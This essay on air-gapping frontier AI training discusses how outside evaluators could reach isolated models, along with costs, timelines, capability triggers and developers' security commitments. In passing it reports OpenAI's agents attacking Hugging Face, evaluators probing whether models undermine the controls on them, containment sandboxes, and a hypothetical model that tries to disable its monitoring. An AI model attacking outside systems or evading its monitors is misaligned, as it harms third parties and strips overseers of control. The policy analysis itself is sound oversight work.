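Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while its developer uses it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators cannot judge by testing the model alone. The paper's main example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that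 hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. If Apollo Research is right, evaluators need access during training and internal use, the stages an air gap would seal off.

### What has to cross the boundary

Some kinds of access conflict with isolation much more than others.

| Kind of access | What the evaluator does | What crosses the boundary | Effect of an air gap |
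|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Sets tasks and reads the answers | Text in both directions | Remote testing ends; testing on site can continue |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further, for example to see how dangerous it could become | Training examples in, test results out | Staff must screen the examples and carry them in; the tuned model stays inside |
| Internal activations | Records the numbers the model calculates as it reads | Up to several megabytes per token | Analysis has to happen inside |
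| Full weights | Runs software that can read or change any part of the model | Nothing, if the software comes to the weights | Work continues inside, under strict rules about code |
| Documents and interviews | Checks the company's evidence and procedures | Text, and whatever people remember | Little change, unless the documents are on the isolated network |

An evaluator's queries fit easily through a capped connection. If an evaluator ran 1,000 tasks that each produced 100,000 tokens, the output would be about 400 megabytes, less than 1 percent of the yearly output that RAND's suggested SL4 cap would allow for the example model. RAND's ban on third parties presumably does not cover queries, since customers send them too. Under a full air gap, someone has to go inside the facility to enter the queries.

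Developers already tend to do fine-tuning themselves because it takes so much computing. OpenAI trained versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes asking outsiders to review the methods and results instead of repeating the work, since few of them had the necessary infrastructure. OpenAI changed the tests in response to their comments. An air gap would hardly affect this kind of review.

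Interpretability is harder to accommodate. A researcher might change one internal value and rerun the model to see whether that value affects a certain answer. Other methods calculate how sensitive the answer is to each weight. Such tools often conflict with RAND's rule against reading the weights directly, but usually only the software needs this access, and the researcher just needs to see the results. Interpretability research is therefore still possible under the signed-code rule that Thiergart and colleagues set for Weight Enclaves.

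That rule suits a finished tool better than open-ended research, where a researcher may rewrite the code dozens of times a day. RAND's isolated room, which has no such rule, would suit interpretability research much better. A developer that wants outsiders to look for unexpected problems inside its model has a good reason to build such a room, even though it gives a malicious visitor more freedom.

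Giving evaluators documents and interviews doesn't expose the weights, so isolating the weights need not affect this kind of access. But an evaluator who learns how a company trains its models can leave knowing valuable methods.

### The arrangements of late 2026

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news story (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks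 a redaction was justified.

OpenAI followed in November with four organizations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The next table shows what each arrangement involves and how it would probably change if the developer air-gapped the model.

| Arrangement | Main access | If the model were air-gapped |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, documents and staff | Interviews continue; work on the model needs vetted people on site |
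| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected checkpoints, training records, monitoring systems and some staff | Needs vetted people on site |
| METR at OpenAI | Answers from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and records of that run | Needs vetted people on site |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their written-out reasoning and OpenAI's alignment tests | Needs vetted people on site; vetting could take longer than the six-week project |
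| Goodfire at OpenAI | The model's internal activity, analyzed with Goodfire's own software | Ends unless OpenAI checks and signs the software |
| Government institutes | Tests of new models | Remote testing ends; officials with clearances could work inside |

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Anthropic's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, supplies their devices and decides whether to grant further requests, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

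Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of organizations but argues that the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

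These limits come from the companies' own choices about secrecy. Neither company's arrangement requires an air gap, which would add further limits. However, people who already work on company premises with company devices are much closer to meeting SL5 rules than people who test a model from their own offices.

Government institutes would have to change more. To test an air-gapped model's hacking ability, for example, the UK's AISI would have to bring a copy of one of its simulated networks inside the air gap, and the developer would have to check the copy for hidden malicious code. Excluding private evaluators would also affect official oversight, because governments draw on them. METR, for example, works with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

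### Three ways to let evaluators in

A developer could treat evaluators as residents, vetting them like its own staff and giving them similar access. This is the best way to find problems nobody thought to test for, because residents can follow up a surprising result the same day and ask the engineers about it in person. But residency is slow to start. If top-tier vetting took four months, the vetting alone would take as long as Apollo Research's whole project. Places are also scarce, since two teams of six would fill 12 of the 50 that RAND allows in an isolated room.

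Residents are also insiders, and attackers target their employers. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to its paid access to public models in March 2026, and in May tried to reach internal data through a system METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information but regards both incidents as near misses. In February, METR (2026) described precautions that included background checks, code names for unreleased models, and separate compartments for each project. These are reasonable for a small nonprofit but fall far short of what SL5 requires, so a resident's notes would have to stay on the developer's network.

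Strict vetting could also weaken evaluators' independence, because the company could reject a critic on security grounds that outsiders cannot check. The SL5 Standard's restrictions on top-tier staff after they leave could also be a problem, because METR evaluates several competing companies, and someone who knows the secrets of two of them is an attractive recruit for a foreign intelligence service. Having a government agency do the vetting would solve the first problem but not the second.

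The second option is an evaluation room inside the boundary. Visitors would use terminals that can query the model and run approved tools, under escort if they lack top-tier vetting. They could take out only what a reviewer had cleared. Visits are faster to arrange than residency, but visitors depend on the company to choose what they see. Ottenheimer, a harsh critic of METR, reports in *METR DFIR Role* (2026) that when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices, its first two visits covered 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and it got the full set only on the third. This suggests that repeat visits are worth insisting on.

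Reviewing what evaluators take out of the room gives the company another chance to suppress an unwelcome finding. Letting evaluators appeal to someone outside management would help. For example, Transluce can take disputes over redactions to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted report. A developer could give evaluators the same right when a reviewer refuses to release their notes.

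The third option keeps the evaluators outside and brings in only their tests, as code. The developer reviews and signs each test, runs it beside the model, and sends back the scores. Some of the software already exists. METR (2026) has released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of tests, and the intended users include at least one government unit. This option adds no insiders and needs very little outgoing data, so it is the easiest to combine with an air gap.

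It is also the slowest for exploratory work. If each review took two days and an investigation needed 30 revisions, the reviews alone would take 60 days, whereas Transluce's whole project took six weeks. The company would also see every test in advance and could train the model to pass. Evaluators could reduce this risk by preparing many versions of a test and choosing one at random after the review. They would also need some proof that the company ran the test unaltered on the right model. A chip's signed attestation could provide part of that proof if it covers the weights as well as the program and nobody has stolen the signing key.

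Submitted code works well for routine measurements that evaluators repeat on each new checkpoint, but investigating how a model came to misbehave requires researchers inside the air-gapped facility. By using submitted code for the routine work, a developer could keep the number of resident researchers small.

### Whether isolation would weaken outside checks

METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a lot without the weights, though little of what they learn may reach the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

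According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced in October, which covered only set categories. When the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not provide the missing material because doing so might speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

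Defenders of isolation can fairly answer that an air gap did not cause any of this. The company was protecting its methods from competitors and would have done so whatever network its models ran on. A company might even show evaluators more at a secure site, since it would have less reason to fear a leak. Anthropic argues for embedding evaluators on the grounds that they can see material too sensitive to publish and then give the public their conclusions.

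There is evidence that giving outside evaluators access can expose a misleading public account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR, which had read both versions, calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and it needed access to the documents but not to the model to do this.

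The other side's best evidence is a review METR published in May. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any major field. The lack of such reports is evidence only if many people have used the model. If a developer isolated a model and never released it, evaluators would have to rely much more on what the company gave them.

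Publication rules could make this worse. Transluce is allowed to examine at least one internal-only model at OpenAI but not to publish results about it. If companies keep their strongest models on isolated networks for their own research, as the SL5 Standard envisages, a rule like this would limit the public to independent findings about weaker models. A developer could allow evaluators to publish findings about its strongest models without weakening its security, because reporting that a model tried to disable its monitoring reveals nothing about how to build the model.

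Some critics think voluntary arrangements cannot work even without an air gap. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The last point matters more under isolation, because a company that controls all access to a model can end an evaluation by withdrawing that access, and no outside researcher could continue the work on a public version.

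The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A legal right of entry would be much harder to revoke than an invitation. Government evaluators could also hold security clearances, which would make vetting easier. But they might have to classify what they found, and a government that wants the model for its own military or intelligence agencies is not a neutral judge of its risks. Independent evaluators would still be a useful check on both the company and the government, and they would need their own right to publish.

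The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in 2027, government evaluators would arrive in 2028 or 2029, which is also when the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to isolate their models. A company designing a sealed site now would therefore be wise to include rooms for evaluators, since adding shielded space and vetting people later could take years.

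## Costs, timing and a worked estimate of the benefit

Premise 7 of the argument for isolation is that the gain exceeds the cost at the time of adoption. No developer has published what it costs to isolate frontier training, and nobody knows how likely theft is. The available figures can still show how large the gain would have to be to justify the cost and which assumptions matter most.

### What isolation would cost

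The best figure for construction is Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 facilities. That covers whole data centers, which developers would mostly have to pay for anyway, and he does not say how much security adds to the cost. Thiergart and colleagues do not price their requirements.

Delay could cost more than guards and shielding do. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life, which is more than 5 percent of its total value. If the loss is proportional to the data center's size and the length of the delay, a 1-gigawatt campus that opened three months late because of its security features would lose more than $1.2 billion. Keeping each training run on one campus also rules out some sites, and nobody appears to have estimated what that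 restriction costs.

Slower research may be an even larger cost, but the evidence on it is indirect. OpenAI tightened its research environments in 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models and "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs could not resume until engineers moved them to the new environments. Monitoring the models took roughly 20 percent as much computing as the inference being monitored.

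OpenAI did this mainly to contain its own models, and it did not go as far as an air gap. Some of the delay came from changing existing systems in a hurry, which a purpose-built site would avoid. The figures therefore show that stricter isolation can delay frontier research by weeks, but not how much an air gap would slow research in normal use.

Anthropic has come closest to measuring that. Its *Previous goals* describes a plan to simulate isolated networks at very small scale, with a few limited remote connections, and to analyze the likely costs and timelines. Anthropic postponed the deadline from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements. In October, it reported that it had spent most of the effort running its usual work in prototype environments to test how much productivity would suffer. It has not published the results. It also did little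 work on physical security, so its tests would miss much of the inconvenience of working in guarded rooms.

Thiergart warned in 2025 that dividing up information as strictly as US government programs do would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She also thought it would be extremely hard to get top engineers to move to a data center in the desert. The SL5 Standard would let them work from city offices instead.

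Isolating the servers that customers use would cost far more. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is about $185 million a day, and nearly all of it presumably depends on connected servers. Profit would fall by less than revenue, because the company would no longer pay to serve customers and could use the chips for research. A developer that isolates only its training avoids this loss.

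A developer that isolates its training could lose ground to rivals that do not. If isolation slowed its progress by 10 percent, the figure Aschenbrenner used as an example, it would lose about 1.2 months a year, or 2.4 months over two years. That would be a large part of a US lead over China of only a few months. No one has measured the real slowdown.

### An estimate with invented numbers

The probabilities in this estimate are invented and only show how the reasoning works. Suppose that in one year a state has these chances of stealing a developer's weights:

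- 30 percent by hacking the training site
- 10 percent through an insider
- 3 percent through an implant
- 20 percent from the connected inference fleet

If the four chances are independent, the chance that every route fails is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.80, or 49 percent. The chance of theft is therefore 51 percent.

The table assumes that isolation cuts the first risk from 30 to 2 percent, and that equally good protection cuts the fleet's risk from 20 to 2 percent. Two rows also assume that the state responds by trying harder to recruit employees, which doubles the insider risk. The last two columns use unrounded figures.

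| Scenario | Chance of theft | Fall, in percentage points | Loss that justifies each $1 billion of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No isolation | 51 percent | | |
| Training isolated | 32 percent | 20 | $5.1 billion |
| Training isolated, insider risk doubles | 39 percent | 12 | $8.4 billion |
| Only the fleet protected | 40 percent | 11 | $9.1 billion |
| Training isolated and fleet protected | 16 percent | 35 | $2.9 billion |
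| Both, insider risk doubles | 25 percent | 26 | $3.9 billion |

The last column comes from a break-even rule. Isolation pays when the reduction in the probability of theft, multiplied by the loss a theft would cause, exceeds the cost of isolation. If isolating training costs $4 billion a year and lowers the chance of theft by 20 percentage points, it pays when a theft would do more than about $20 billion of damage.

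Doing both lowers the risk by more than the sum of the two separate reductions, because an air gap is worth more when the other routes are safer. In this example, isolation removes 28 points of remote risk, but this helps only if no other route succeeds, which happens 70 percent of the time. Multiplying the two gives the 20-point fall.

Whether an air gap is worth the cost also depends on what the developer would do without one. If a cap on outbound data had already cut the remote risk from 30 to 10 percent, an air gap would lower the total risk by less than 6 percentage points. Each $1 billion spent on the air gap would then be justified only if the potential loss were at least about $18 billion. An air gap might also work less well against an OC5 operation. If it cut the remote risk only from 30 to 20 percent, the total risk would fall by 7 points.

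The size of the loss probably matters most, because it varies much more than the probabilities do. It might be under $1 billion if rivals can soon download an equivalent model, and over $100 billion if the model could decide a military or economic contest. A developer could be wrong about every probability by a factor of two and still make the right decision in both cases.

Real risks are not independent, since a state that badly wants a model will try every route at once, so closing one route helps less than the table suggests. The table also omits some benefits because it counts only theft of weights. An air gap makes remote sabotage harder and keeps the developer's own models from reaching outside systems.

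The same rule works with months of lead instead of dollars. Suppose a theft would erase a four-month lead over a foreign rival. A 20-point fall in the chance of theft saves an average of 0.8 months a year, which is less than the 1.2 months lost to a 10 percent slowdown. Isolation would be worthwhile only if it slowed research by less than about 6.5 percent. With a 12-month lead, it would be worthwhile up to a slowdown of almost 20 percent.

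Aschenbrenner's case for accepting a 10 percent slowdown is therefore weak when the lead is short. It is stronger if the stolen model can do AI research, because the thief could then gain more than the current lead.

### Building the option before it is needed

A developer that isolates too early slows its research to protect models hardly worth stealing. If it waits too long, a thief may have already copied the model, or an attacker may have already compromised the site.

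Long construction times make the choice harder. Suppose a theft would do $5 billion of damage now, and that figure doubles every year. With the costs in the earlier example, isolation would break even in two years, when the damage reaches $20 billion. If a secure site takes two years to build, the developer has to start now to have it ready by then, even though isolating today would cost four times what it saves.

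To deal with this, Nevo and the SL5 Task Force propose that a developer start now on the parts of SL5 that Thiergart and colleagues say it cannot add at short notice, such as shielded buildings, security features in chips, and staff vetting. From 2028 or 2029, the developer could then switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to, or within three to six months according to the task force's project page.

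Nevo argues that creating this option does not in itself slow AI progress. That seems mostly right, because researchers could use a shielded building normally until the company activated its strictest rules. But money spent on the option could not be spent on chips, and features such as shielded racks could delay construction.

As another invented example, suppose it costs an extra $2 billion to build the slow parts of an air gap in advance, and this lets a developer isolate 18 months sooner when it needs to. If isolation would by then save $6 billion a year more than it cost, those 18 months are worth $9 billion. Preparing pays if the chance of needing the air gap is above about 22 percent, so it can make sense even for a developer that thinks it probably never will.

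The six-month switch is the weakest part of the plan. Nobody has tried to move a frontier developer's research onto an isolated network that quickly, and staff who have never worked under the new rules would have to learn them while trying to keep up with competitors. Regular practice on a small isolated site would make the six-month target more credible, and Nevo's proposed pilot sites could provide some of it.

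### Whether AI progress has overtaken the target dates

The SL5 option may come too late for the first models that can automate AI research. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly do the work of large, top-tier research teams, or dramatically speed it up, "as soon as early 2027". Even if the SL5 option were ready at the start of 2028 and took only three months to activate, it would arrive about a year later. Thiergart said in May 2025 that the work had to happen within one to two years and that the effort was probably already about three years late.

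Anthropic's date is the earliest it considers plausible, not a forecast. In August the company still rated the risk from automated research as low. But a commentary on its risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that it was less confident in that rating because its best tests had become too easy for the models. METR's October estimate of the speedup at Anthropic also suggests the early date is realistic.

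Anthropic's views on isolation also changed during the year. In May, it said early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". In October, it said it had begun putting the controls it had identified into production and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It did not say how isolated these environments would be, and the plan covers inference, not training.

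The 2028 and 2029 dates therefore look late, but the option would still be worth having. Later models will probably be more valuable than the first ones that can automate research, and a state that fails to steal one model will try to steal the next. Until the option is ready, developers would have to use partial measures such as outbound caps and confidential computing.

Because the switch takes six months, a developer also needs early warning. If computing and methods improve at the rates used earlier, the effective computing behind frontier models grows almost fourfold in that time. A developer that waited for a model to pass a danger threshold before starting the switch would finish long after someone could have stolen that model. To avoid this, the developer would need to act on a forecast, or on a lower threshold that its models will reach at least six months earlier.

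### What would trigger isolation

Like the SL5 Standard, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* have thresholds for automated research, but they attach very different security measures to them. The *Preparedness Framework* covers automated research under AI self-improvement, one of the three areas it tracks. OpenAI's strictest measures so far, described in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), came from its threshold for hacking ability instead.

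| Source | Trigger | Security response |
|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues | The company is close to fully automated AI research | SL5, with an isolated network |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation for the whole industry |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" ability to improve AI | Security controls, but no RAND level |
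| OpenAI, August 2026 | The company cannot rule out "Critical" hacking ability | Isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption for weights |

Anthropic's most ambitious recommendation is SL4, which seems one level too low for the company's aim. Anthropic wants developers to show that even teams backed by top-tier states could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. SL4 is meant to stop those states' standard operations, but a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation. SL4 also allows capped connections, so it does not require an air gap.

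The second part of Anthropic's trigger is also poorly suited to deciding when to guard against theft. Anthropic wants to detect runaway progress, so under the rule it has used since July, steady overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if AI made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. But a model that greatly speeds up research is worth stealing whether or not its developer's overall progress is accelerating. A better trigger for isolation would be how much a stolen copy could help a rival.

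On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. It therefore paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. Hacking ability is an easier trigger to test for than automated research, and a model with this ability would be dangerous in the hands of criminals as well as states. But this trigger gives less warning, because OpenAI found out only once the model existed, when a thief might already have had a checkpoint.

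### What developers have promised

No leading developer appears to have committed to air-gapping its training at any level of capability, or to have publicly claimed a RAND security level in 2026. Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but cannot guarantee how well its defenses will work against future attackers. It left sophisticated and state-compromised insiders out of its 2025 security standard partly because the dangers that most concerned it then did not depend on stolen weights. That reasoning will not apply to a model whose main danger is that a rival state could use it for research.

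Anthropic has set itself a deadline of July 1, 2027, to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. It expects to have met most of its safety goals by the time AI can automate research, but if AI can do that in early 2027, the deadline will be too late.

OpenAI's promises are vaguer. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 version did not specify what the company would do if a model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching such thresholds.

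OpenAI has isolated training more than its framework required. It now trains models in environments with no internet connection, according to a Japanese news story, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If monitoring software detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the research environments as sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach but may leave the surrounding systems connected. This is probably not an air gap, which would leave no connection to monitor. OpenAI designed the sandboxes to keep models in, though using them around training may also make theft harder. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack showed isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

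### Anthropic's February 2026 change

Anthropic used to make a stronger promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version (Anthropic, 2026), which separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. SL4 is one of the industry recommendations.

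Anthropic's main reason is that pausing alone may make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Security was also part of the reason. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that protection against leading states was not currently possible and would need government help.

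Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about model releases, because the company promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one.

Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors can make such a case, it will match their precautions. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies have similarly capable models and at least one has weak security. Anthropic says it might pause even then, but it does not promise to.

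### Whether one company can isolate alone

A company can isolate its training without anyone's permission, but it gains less if its rivals do not do the same. Suppose three companies have equally good models, and each faces the 51 percent chance of theft from the earlier example. The chance that a state steals at least one model is about 88 percent. If one company isolates its training and protects its fleet, its own risk falls to 16 percent, but the chance that the state steals at least one of the three models falls only to 80 percent. If all three companies take both measures, that chance falls to 41 percent.

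Acting alone makes more sense for a company that is clearly ahead, because a thief cannot get an equally good model elsewhere, or for one whose own expected losses from theft would fall by more than the cost of isolation. But a company usually bears only part of the harm. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion and society as a whole $50 billion, cutting the risk by 20 percentage points is worth $1 billion to the company and $10 billion to society. If isolation cost $4 billion, it would be worthwhile for society but not for the company.

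A voluntary agreement could close some of this gap, but each company would be tempted to do less than it promised, and outsiders would struggle to tell. The precedents are weak. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If several companies have a rule like this, one careless release could lead them all to lower their standards.

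A law could set the same minimum for every large US developer, so that none could gain an advantage over the others by skipping security. It would not bind foreign competitors, so the US would still lose some speed. Such a law would have little to build on so far. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) found that no federal agency is responsible for analyzing new risks to data centers, coordinating with the industry and leading the response to an attack. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law that would classify the theft of a model's weights, or malicious changes to them, as a critical safety incident. That would give security more legal weight but fall far short of requiring isolation.

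Technical standards are also at an early stage. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop included talks on the SL5 Standard and a RAND standard for SL3. Lawmakers would find it easier to require SL3 or SL4 now, and pay to keep SL5 possible later, than to write a detailed air-gap rule that no company has tested.

The government could also make isolation cheaper. Thiergart suggests giving companies that reach a certain security level access to cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. Faster permits and grid connections would be especially valuable. Opening a secure 1-gigawatt campus six months earlier would save the developer more than $2.5 billion by the Carnegie Endowment's estimate, and that saving could pay for much of the extra security.
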